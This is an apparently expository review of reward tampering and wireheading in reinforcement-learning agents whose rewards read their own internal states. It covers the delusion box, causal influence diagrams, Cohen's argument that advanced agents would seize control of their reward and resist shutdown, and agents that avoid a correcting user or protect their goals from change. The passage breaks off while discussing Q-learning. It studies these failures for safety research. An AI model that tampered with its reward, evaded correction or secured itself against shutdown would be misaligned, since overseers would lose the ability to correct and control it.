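# Incentive problems for agents whose reward depends on their own internal states

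## Rewards that read the agent's own state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores its behavior. The reward usually depends on something outside the program, such as the points in a video game or a person's rating of an answer. Some designs instead compute it from something inside the program, such as how badly it predicted what would happen next, how "hungry" it is, how sure it is of an answer, or what a detector finds in its neural activity. Designers often do this because outside rewards are rare or outside checks are expensive. But the program can raise this kind of reward either by doing the task that normally produces the inner state or by changing the state without doing the task.

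The second way is a form of wireheading, which means raising the reward signal by acting on the process that produces it instead of doing the task. The word goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe them in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Each rat had an electrode in its brain's pleasure center and could switch it on by pressing a button. The rats kept pressing the button and forgot to eat and sleep.

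### Terms

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the standard picture. The agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything outside it. The agent acts, the environment returns a new situation and a reward, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed so far. The reward function is the formula or program that computes the reward from some information, often about the environment.

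*Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when the agent knows exactly how it works, because the computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This rule is harder to maintain when the reward reads an internal state (anything inside the agent that a reward could read), because the agent may be able to change the formula's input even if the designer prevents it from changing the formula. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the reward the agent observes from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind.

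Agents rarely see the whole situation. A robot sees one camera image at a time and has to infer the rest from memory. Its belief state is its internal summary of what past observations and actions say about the world, and its predictive model is the part that produces this summary and makes forecasts from it. Everitt and colleagues state what a good summary must do. For a given policy,

P(future observations | all past observations and actions) = P(future observations | belief state).

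Forecasts from the summary alone match forecasts from the full history. The summary can be a list of probabilities over the possible hidden situations, or the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which carries numbers forward from one step to the next.

A neural network has no labeled slot for "the door is locked", though. Each of its layers turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, which are the network's representation of the input at that layer. To find a concept in the activations, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations and predicts whether the concept is present. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in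 *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write this as g(z) = ⟨z, v⟩ + b, where z is the list of activations, v the list of weights and b the constant. They call g a reader. "Reader" is also a useful word for any function that turns an internal state into a number used in the reward.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Fel et al., 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, warns that a successful probe shows only that information is available in the activations, not whether the network uses it. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. A change in the probe's score therefore need not mean a change in what the network does.

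### Four kinds of reward

**Curiosity.** When a task rarely gives rewards, a designer can reward the agent for surprise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces the idea to two proposals that Schmidhuber made in 1991. The first rewards the agent in proportion to the prediction error of its world model. The second rewards improvement in the model, because an agent rewarded for raw error keeps earning reward from noise that cannot be predicted. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues returned to prediction error but measured it on learned image features that leave out whatever cannot affect the agent.

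Noise remained a problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long runs. The agents had found a place where their world models always failed, and had not altered the models themselves. Because the reward rises with the agent's ignorance, whatever its source, a poor learning algorithm or too simple a model causes the same problem in a world with no randomness, as the study notes.

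*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defined reward as the meeting of physiological needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a need as a deviation of the body from its set point. A drive function measures the body's overall deviation, and the reward for an event is the drop in drive that the event causes. Food is rewarding to a hungry animal because it moves the animal back toward the set point.

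In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) built an artificial version with three needs, which are to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1. The drive is the sum of their squares, D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃², and the reward at each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. All three needs start at 0.5, so the drive starts at 0.75. If picking up a key takes one need to zero and the others don't change, the drive falls to 0.5 and the agent earns 0.25. Metoyer gave some agents an action that sets all three needs to zero, which would earn 0.75 from the same starting point.

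Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to seeking physiological stability. This is reassuring for animals, which can hardly keep their blood sugar steady without eating, but an artificial agent may have easier ways to keep an internal variable steady.

Language models can learn to reason from problems whose answers a computer can check, but many problems have no such answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) presents Intuitor, a method that rewards a model only for its own confidence, measured by self-certainty, in the hope that the model is more confident when it is right. Lu, Yang and colleagues caution in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) that confidence and correctness can diverge during training.

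In a related but cruder scheme, the model writes an answer and then grades it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, model this as a two-part action, an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1, where the reward is g. Any answer followed by a grade of 1 therefore earns the maximum. This is a borderline case of a reward that depends on an internal state, because it depends on what the model reports about its answer and not on any confidence behind the report.

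**Probe scores.** In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to retract or correct its own false claims. Checking each attempt with a stronger model and web search is expensive, so they had the stronger model grade a set of examples and trained two probes to imitate the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections. They then used the probe scores in the reward, at roughly a ninetieth of the cost per attempt. Fel and colleagues describe a reward that falls when a probe finds an unwanted concept, such as harmfulness.

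It matters a good deal whose activations the probe reads. A live reader applies the probe to the model in training, while a frozen reader applies it to an unchanging copy of an earlier model, which reads the same text. Prasad and colleagues used a frozen reader, as did *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice problems. Strictly speaking, a frozen reader reads how an older copy represents the agent's output, not the agent's own state.

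### A robot and a door

A small example shows what reading beliefs gains and what it costs. A robot has the job of locking a door. It now believes with probability 0.2 that the door is locked, and it stores this belief as two numbers, (0.2, 0.8), the first for "locked" and the second for "unlocked". It can do one of three things:

- lock the door, which costs 0.3 in time and effort and raises the belief to 0.9;
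- tape a picture of a locked door over its camera, which costs 0.05;
- swap the two stored numbers, so that (0.2, 0.8) becomes (0.8, 0.2), which also costs 0.05.

The swap changes only the storage order. The robot tracks the new order and still assigns probability 0.2 to the door being locked.

One reward function reads the camera image and returns 0.9 for anything that looks like a locked door and 0.2 for the current view. Another reads the first stored number. For both, the net reward is the reading minus the cost.

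| Action | Reader of the camera image | Reader of the first stored number |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lock the door | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Tape up the picture | 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Swap the stored numbers | 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 |

Taping up the picture is the robot's best choice with the camera reader, but with the belief reader it is worse than doing nothing, because the robot remembers taping it up and learns nothing about the door from it. The belief reader removes this shortcut but creates another, since it makes the swap worth 0.75, more than the 0.6 for acting honestly.

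If the robot believes with probability p that the door is locked, the swap earns 1 − p − 0.05, which is more than locking earns whenever p is below 0.35. This new shortcut therefore earns the most when the robot is surest that the door is unlocked. Raising the penalty for the swap above 0.2 would make locking the best choice again at the present belief, if the designer could keep the penalty that high.

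Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that collects diamonds and can also stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. In another of their examples, two predictive models store the same 90% belief, one as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function that reads the raw numbers would encourage opposite behavior under the two models. As a fix, they propose that the agent judge future events with its current predictive model.

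### Two senses of "incentive"

Whether a real robot would make the swap depends on how it comes to act, and here the word "incentive" covers two different things.

In the first sense, the agent plans, using a model of what each action leads to, including what a swap does to the robot's memory. The robot works out the right-hand column of the table and chooses the swap because it predicts 0.75, even if it has never tried a swap. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a mathematical version and applies it to a system that recommends content. If shifting a user's opinions brings more clicks, controlling those opinions is a means to reward. These definitions identify what would increase reward, but they don't establish why a particular agent acts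 as it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes this distinction explicit and reserves the word "intention" for the reasons behind an agent's choice of policy.

The second sense involves no foresight. The robot tries out different behaviors, and training strengthens those that score above average. Suppose the robot works under the belief reader and starts by locking, taping and swapping a third of the time each. The average net reward is 0.5. Swapping earns 0.75 and locking earns 0.6, so training strengthens both, while taping earns only 0.15 and fades out. The average then lies between 0.6 and 0.75, which puts locking below average, so training weakens it too. The robot ends up swapping without any model of its memory or of the reward. If it had never tried swapping, the same process would have settled on locking.

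Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that under the common training methods known as policy gradients, reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become something the agent wants. Suppose a trainer has rewarded a robot for putting trash in a can. If the robot later works out that a button produces the reward, nothing in its training so far gives it a reason to press the button. Turner grants that a robot that hits the button by accident early on would become more likely to hit it again, and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model the effects of pressing it. That advice is harder to follow when the reward is read live from the network's own activations, because those activations are the "button" and every training update changes them.

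Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, define terms that fit both senses. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers, and an otherwise bad guess about one makes the other easier to predict later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best, and the learners often began to exploit it. The incentive was present from the start, and adding the outer loop revealed it, even though the loop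 only copied learners that had scored well.

Most formal work on reward tampering concerns agents that plan, while most experiments on neural networks concern what training strengthens. Fel and colleagues choose their terms to reflect this difference, since they "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation", the procedure that computes how to adjust a network's weights. Results about planning do not automatically apply to training, or the reverse. A design may give a planning robot no reason to touch its stored beliefs, while training still strengthens a swap that happened by accident. Metoyer also reports agents that neglected the task after training, although the best policy for their reward would have completed it.

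## Why an agent paid for an inner state may produce the state directly

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner described rats that could produce their reward signal directly, through electrodes in their brains. Any agent that can control its reward signal can do something similar, whether the signal comes from the outside world or from the agent's own memory.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put an idealized artificial agent in this position. Everything the environment sends to the agent first passes through a "delusion box". With each action, the agent makes a move in the world and writes a program for the box to run. At first the box passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can make it output anything. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, calls the box "in a sense a formalization of the notion of wireheading".

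Suppose the agent is a reinforcement learner, and its reward, a number between 0 and 1, arrives as part of each observation. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Without the box it expects some average reward r̄, which is below 1 because honest work rarely goes perfectly. The agent may not be sure that it has such a box, so let P be the probability it gives to having one. Ring and Orseau then compare two values:

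value of using the box > P × 1

value of not using it < P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

The second line is generous to honest work, since it grants the agent full reward in every world without a box. Even so, the agent prefers the box once P is greater than P × r̄ + 1 − P, which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The task enters the formula only through r̄. An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will switch by the time P passes 2/3, and one that expects 0.9 will switch by about 0.91. Expecting more from honest work raises the threshold, but the agent can still reach it by exploring until it is nearly certain about the box, as Hibbard points out.

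Ring and Orseau also consider agents that receive no reward from outside. A goal-seeking agent earns 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the reward. If honest work would take 10 steps but a sequence of 3 observations would satisfy the goal, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so its reward already depends on an inner state. It programs the box to output something predictable, such as endless zeros. Both agents have to replace their observations and so lose sight of the world, whereas the reinforcement learner needs to fake only its reward and can keep observing the world.

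The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent. It starts with a prior probability for every environment it might be in, and its reward increases with the amount of that probability its observations rule out. This reward also comes from the agent's own beliefs, but the agent can't get it from the box. The agent wrote the box's program, so it learns nothing new about the outside world from the output. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal agent of this kind will therefore not keep using the box. Rewarding an inner state thus invites the shortcut only if the agent can bring about that state with inputs of its own making.

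The drawback of a knowledge-seeking agent is that it has no goal except learning. Hibbard calls its utility function very specialized and looks for a remedy that would suit agents with other goals. The agent also chooses actions that make its inputs as unpredictable as possible, so it would probably stay in front of a television that changes channels at random, as Burda and colleagues' curious agents did.

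Ring and Orseau present these claims as "statements" and "arguments", not theorems. They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so an agent with a guaranteed reward of 1 could lose it. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's current program is a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. The optimal reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

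### Causal influence diagrams

The delusion box requires a separate argument for each type of agent. A more general way to identify possible incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, which is a graph of decisions, events and rewards. Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams throughout their work on tampering.

In the diagram, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes, and circles for everything else that can vary, such as whether a door is locked. A solid arrow means that the first node may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the first node's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

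The last step is to look for directed paths, in which all the arrows point the same way. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives A → B → C as an example, while A ← B → C is a path but not a directed one. Influencing X can be a means to reward only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

The reward of the robot that has to lock a door depends on its camera image. One directed path runs from the robot's decision to the door, then to the image, and then to the reward. Daylight also affects the image, but the robot can't affect the daylight, so changing it can't be a means to reward. The robot's wheels may scratch the floor, but this can't be a means to reward either if scratches don't affect the reward.

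If the reward depends on the door itself and the robot uses the image only to decide what to do next, the image can affect the reward only through the robot's later decisions. The robot's only reason to influence the image is then to make it more informative, for example by wiping the lens.

Everitt and colleagues use these rules only to show that an incentive is absent. If a correct diagram has no directed path through X, the agent has no incentive to influence X. A path doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another. For example, a reward function that returns 0.5 for every image still has an arrow coming in from the image, but an agent would gain nothing by faking the image. Each missing arrow is an assumption about the world, so a proof that an incentive is absent depends on those assumptions being true.

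### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its job is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. At each step,

reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The two θ values make up the changeable part of the reward function. The designer wants +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with the signs reversed. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares each flip one of the values when the agent steps on them.

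Suppose one diamond and two rocks are within reach. An agent that visits the user can earn at most 1 per step, from the diamond. If it avoids the user and keeps the faulty values, it can earn 2, from the rocks. If it also steps once on the square that flips the diamond value, both values become +1 and it can earn 3. The optimal standard agent therefore avoids the user, flips the diamond value, and collects all three objects.

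Changing the θ values to get more reward is tampering with the reward function. The agent's action is meant to affect the reward through the layout of the grid, but there is a second path through the θ values. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function (their Claim 1), though an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum everywhere has nothing to gain from doing so. Remedies such as current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent judges all future events by its present reward function, try to remove this second path.

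Avoiding the user counts as tampering here as much as flipping a value does, because the designer was relying on the correction. Whether an action is tampering therefore depends on someone's decision about which squares count as the reward function and which conditions the agent ought to respect, as well as on what physically happens in the grid.

In another version the reward function stays fixed, but the agent sees only four squares near it, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, and the fakes move with the agent. A fifth fake would clear them all, so to get the most reward, the agent fills the four visible squares with fakes and then walks to the goal area.

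This is tampering with the input to the reward function (Claim 6). The agent's action changes the relation between the world and the camera, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. This is harder to guard against in one respect, because a designer can run a reward function on any input to see what it returns, but can't so easily check what a camera records in every possible condition.

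An agent that fakes its own observations may lose information it needs for planning, which gives it a reason not to fake them. That reason disappears if the reward function and the agent use separate observations, since the agent can then corrupt the reward function's observations and leave its own intact.

### The path through the agent's own representation

Now let the door robot's reward read the first of the two numbers in which it stores its belief. The diagram gains a node for the stored numbers and another for the order in which the robot stores them. Its three actions then reach the reward by different paths:

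- **Lock the door:** decision → door → camera image → stored numbers → reward
- **Tape up a picture:** decision → what the camera faces → camera image → stored numbers → reward
- **Swap the numbers:** decision → storage order → stored numbers → reward

Taping is still possible, although it now earns less than doing nothing, so the agent has a path to it but no incentive. The new path is swapping, which does not touch the door, the camera or the reward formula and changes only what the number in the formula means.

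This is a kind of input tampering, in Everitt and colleagues' terms, with the input inside the agent. A robot that fakes an image loses information, which gives it a reason not to. It has no such reason to avoid swapping a pair of numbers, because the swapped pair contains the same information as long as the robot keeps track of the order.

A designer can erase the arrow from the decision to the storage order if the robot has a fixed memory layout and no access to it. This is much harder for an agent that keeps learning. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent's predictive model can change through further training as well as through tampering, and the agent's actions help determine what data it trains on. Its decision can therefore affect its experience, which affects its training, then how it encodes beliefs, and finally its reward. The designer can't lock the representation away like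 a camera in a case, because the agent has to change it in order to learn.

### Would an advanced agent use the path?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent rewarded for an inner state would produce that state directly. They consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent must work out what the reward was for. One possible answer is that its goal is simply for the reward to be sent, and no observation can refute this.

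In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent can form two hypotheses: its reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit all its past experience. To test them, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the hypothesis about the box. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and ensure that nobody ever interferes.

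The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption, but expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.
3. It does not start out heavily biased toward the hypothesis its designers prefer. A chess program probably would, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers on planet Earth.
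4. Experiments are cheap. This fails for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards.
5. The agent's actions are rich enough to make a takeover of its reward possible.
6. An advanced enough agent will beat weaker opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

Whether testing is worthwhile depends heavily on the bias and the time horizon. In an invented example, honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1, and running a test forfeits one step's reward. An agent that gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.2 expects the test to gain it 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for each remaining step, so testing is worthwhile if at least 8 steps remain. If the probability is one in a billion, testing is worthwhile only if more than 1.5 billion steps remain.

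Trainers might try to create such a bias by showing the agent the sheet of paper and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen says they would need a signal to mark them, such as a button. The agent could then believe that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This belief is a little more complicated than the one without the button, and Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether enough such complications would lead the agent to a different belief.

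When the reward depends on an inner state, the fourth assumption looks easier to satisfy. With a single swap, at a penalty of 0.05, the door robot can test whether its reward comes from the door or from the first stored number, and it doesn't have to overpower anyone. Keeping the reward is harder. When the interviewers asked why an agent wouldn't just edit its own code, Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so the edit would help only if the agent also secured the computer. An agent that cares about the distant future would keep using resources even to cut the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. This is why he and his coauthors wrote in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with human survival.

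The main objection is to the first assumption, and it builds on Turner's point that a trained agent need not come to want reward. An agent may fully understand where its reward comes from and still not pursue it. For example, it could use the score in an unfamiliar video game to learn which moves work, while wanting to win by the rules. New evidence would then change its methods but not its aims. Such an agent behaves just like a reward maximizer until it gets a chance to cheat.

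Cohen argues that an agent that keeps facing new games can't know in advance what counts as success. It has to treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. If an agent collects far more reward than any person could, he asks, "is that really going to happen without trying?" The interviewers raised evolution as a counterexample, since it selected people for leaving descendants and few people make that their aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and selects only on what has actually happened, while a training algorithm can also test behavior in imagined situations. Evolution has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm with a model of the world could prepare an agent for such an opportunity before it arose.

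This answer is persuasive for agents that must discover their goal as they act, as Cohen and colleagues define theirs. It is weaker for agents whose aims are settled by the end of training and who treat reward, at most, as evidence about how to achieve those aims. Cohen accepts that such agents are possible but, in his terms, they have an enormous bias toward one explanation of where reward comes from. Whether ordinary training produces that bias is an empirical question.

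## The view that the agent's present goal should judge the future

An agent that can rewrite its own reward function can score highly by making the function return the maximum for everything. The oldest proposed remedy still lets the agent rewrite the function, but has it judge every possible future by its present goal. The agent then gains nothing from a future in which it scores well only because it has adopted an easier goal.

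### Schmidhuber's machine and Dewey's learner

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and a utility function, typically the expected total of future rewards. The program makes a rewrite only after the searcher proves that making it now yields more utility than leaving the code alone.

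Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is more useful than leaving the code alone. If it leaves the code alone, it keeps searching, so the value of that option includes any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber says the machine can't switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises enormous rewards, because it would first have to prove that the switch is useful by its present utility function. The proof requirement also makes the machine pass up good rewrites whose value it can't prove.

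The rule protects the formula but not its inputs. Rewards reach the machine as inputs, so a machine whose goal is to increase them could still do so with something like a delusion box.

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed an agent that does not know its goal in advance. It assigns a probability to each of several candidate utility functions and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. Everitt and colleagues count Dewey among those who discussed the remedy. However, as the online post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, his agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would assign in that future, rather than simply by its present goal.

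In an invented example, a robot thinks it equally likely that its owner wants the door locked or the windows washed, and it has time for only one job. Locking the door is worth 1 if the owner wants that. The robot is bad at washing windows, so doing that is worth only 0.4 if the owner wants it. If the robot locks the door without asking, it expects 0.5. If it asks first and does what the owner says, Dewey's rule gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7, so it asks.

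A robot that judges by its present probabilities instead locks the door and never asks. It values locking at 0.5 and washing at 0.2 whatever the owner later says, so asking is worth ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35, less than the 0.5 for locking the door.

Dewey's rule has its own weakness, which is that an agent can expect to gain by manipulating the evidence about its goal. Suppose the robot can play itself a recording of its owner saying "lock the door", and its updating rule treats the recording as good evidence. The robot then expects a value of 1 from playing the recording, which is more than it expects from asking. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) warn that some agents that learn their goals may alter their own inputs to make the evidence favor an easier goal.

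### One change to the sum

Everitt and colleagues call the remedy current-reward-function optimization and write it as the change of a single subscript. Let S_t be the state of the world at step t, Θ_t the reward function that the agent has at that step, and R(S_t; Θ_t) the reward that this function gives to that state. At the present step k, a standard agent maximizes

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed from t = k + 1 to the last step.

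Under current-reward-function optimization, it maximizes

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same steps.

The agent's actions can change the later functions Θ_t, but they can't change Θ_k, which was in place before the agent acted.

In the game with rocks and diamonds, a standard agent gained by flipping the value of the diamond. An agent that judges the future by its faulty starting values has no reason to flip anything, because it values the two rocks and the diamond together at 2 − 1 = 1, which is less than the 2 for the rocks alone.

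### Three agents that can edit themselves

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent will protect its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its later selves share them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found where it fails. In their model, each action both affects the world and chooses the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can make any edit at any time. A real machine would have less freedom, so a proof that the agent won't misuse this power also covers agents less able to modify themselves.

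The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 per step once it is indifferent between moves. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ = 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the maximum. The paper's three kinds of agent value this edit very differently.

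| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy expected to act in the future | Value of no edit | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in place at that time | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one that the edit produces | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that it can do no better than to adopt a utility function that always returns 1 (Theorem 14). They warn that, in the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep collecting that score.

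The ignorant agent predicts its future actions as if editing itself could not change them. Such edits therefore make no difference to the value it calculates (Theorem 15), so it has no reason to avoid a ruinous one and might damage its own circuits by accident.

The realistic agent correctly predicts how its edited self would play. From editing its goal, it expects 0.5 now, while its old policy still picks the move, and 0.1 per step afterwards. This comes to 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so it leaves its goal unchanged.

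Theorem 16 extends this to every possible edit. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, then every policy it later gives itself will also act optimally by that function. The proof proceeds one step at a time:

1. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would choose worse than the original after some possible observation.
2. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this mistake lowers the expected value of adopting the new policy.
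3. Nothing makes up for the loss, because the original policy is already optimal after every other observation.
4. Adopting the new policy is therefore worse than keeping the original, and an agent that acts optimally won't do it. Whatever policy it does adopt acts optimally at the next step, where the same argument applies again.

The proof assumes modification independence, meaning that an edit may change which moves the agent makes, but not how the world responds to a given move or the utility of a given course of events.

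Hibbard had already proved a similar result for agents that edit themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Theorem 16 also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. These agents may still edit themselves, for example to run faster, and may even adopt policies that do badly in situations they will never reach. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the inputs, so a realistic agent might still hack the chess program to report wins.

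### Protecting a goal or accepting correction

Judging the future by the present goal creates a new problem if the goal changes anyway, because the agent's behavior can become time-inconsistent. An agent might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after its reward function changes, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning for this inconsistency.

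A TI-considering (time-inconsistency-considering) agent takes into account that its later selves may have different goals. The realistic agent is of this kind. Claim 2 of the paper is that the only reason such an agent may have to influence its reward function is to preserve it, so it protects its goal from corrections as well as accidents. In the game, the agent foresees that after visiting the user it would collect the diamond, which is worth −1 by its present values. It therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks instead, for a value of 2.

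Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out two further problems. If a designer wants the agent's goal to change as it learns, a realistic agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also remove any built-in habit of exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected utility.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will control all its future actions and use them for its present goal. In the game, it expects the same reward of 2 from the rocks whether or not the user corrects it, so it has no reason to avoid the user. After the correction, it plans by the new values and gathers diamonds, as the designer intended. Claim 3 is that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

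The TI-ignoring agent has the same objective as the ignorant agent of 2016. Because it is indifferent to changes in its reward function, it is exposed to accidental changes but also lets a user correct it, though it has no reason to seek correction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice of agent depends on whether it matters more to guard the reward function against accidents or to let the user change it.

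Another design, closer to Dewey's learner, treats the user's corrections as evidence about one fixed but unknown reward function. If this agent trusts the user, it goes to the user as soon as it can. However, the designer has to specify in advance how corrections relate to the intended function, which is hard for corrections the agent has tampered with.

### Three assumptions

Claim 2 requires the reward function to be private, uninformative and state-based, three conditions that together amount to modification independence. Claim 3 requires it only to be private and state-based.

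An agent's reward function can't directly affect the world unless others can inspect it. For example, an agent that bargains with others might rewrite its goals to convince them that it will cooperate.

An uninformative reward function reveals nothing about how the world will respond to actions. If a user's reaction to a changed reward function would teach the agent something useful, a TI-considering agent might change the function just to see what the user does. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later selves won't look at the function, so it expects to learn nothing from changing it.

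With a state-based reward function, the reward for a future moment depends only on the state of the world at that moment, not on the reward function the agent will have by then. If a designer gives a robot a reward of 1 whenever its reward function at that moment is fully satisfied, a future in which the robot has installed a function that is always satisfied receives the full reward. Judging the future by the robot's present goal therefore favors the edit that this remedy is meant to prevent.

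### A representation that can change

This requirement works less well when the reward depends on an internal state, even if the designer never intended to reward satisfaction. The door robot's present reward function is "return the first stored number", and that function still gives a higher reward for swapping the numbers than for locking the door. Keeping the formula fixed doesn't help, because the robot can swap the numbers without changing the formula.

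Whether the reward is state-based depends on what the designer counts as part of the reward function. If the storage order counts as part of the world instead, the reward is state-based and both claims can be true. But then changing the order, like locking the door, is another way to reach a state that the present function rates highly.

If the storage order belongs to the reward function, changing it is tampering. But a later reading depends on the storage order at that step, so the reward is not state-based. To fix this, the robot would have to read its future beliefs using its present storage order. The swapped pair would then still count as a belief of 0.2, and the swap would be worth only 0.15 after its cost of 0.05. Everitt and colleagues use a similar idea when they apply the remedy to beliefs.

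Metoyer's agents have the same problem, because resetting their needs to zero gives them a high reward under the present drive formula. Training a neural network can change how a whole layer encodes information, and that change may be much harder to describe and undo than a swap.

### What ordinary learning algorithms do

The claims so far concern agents that plan. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies common learning algorithms in a related situation, where something overrides the agent's chosen action. A supervisor might stop a robot, or damage might make its movements erratic. The agent's later actions may then not serve its present goal, much as if its later selves had different goals.

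Two of the algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which is the total future reward expected from taking action a in situation s. After every step, both move the estimate toward

reward received + γ × Q(next situation, next action).

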